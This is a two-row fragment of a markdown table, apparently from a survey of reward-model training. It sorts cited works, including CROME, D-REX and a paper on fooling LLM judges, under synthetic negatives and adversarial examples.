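| Synthetic negatives and tiers | *RMBoost*; *HARVE*; *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* | CROME | D-REX (simulated robots and games); ALMoST; *Curriculum-RLAIF*; RRM, as tested by Bukharin and colleagues |
| Adversarial examples | None | None | Bukharin and colleagues; Tamber and colleagues |
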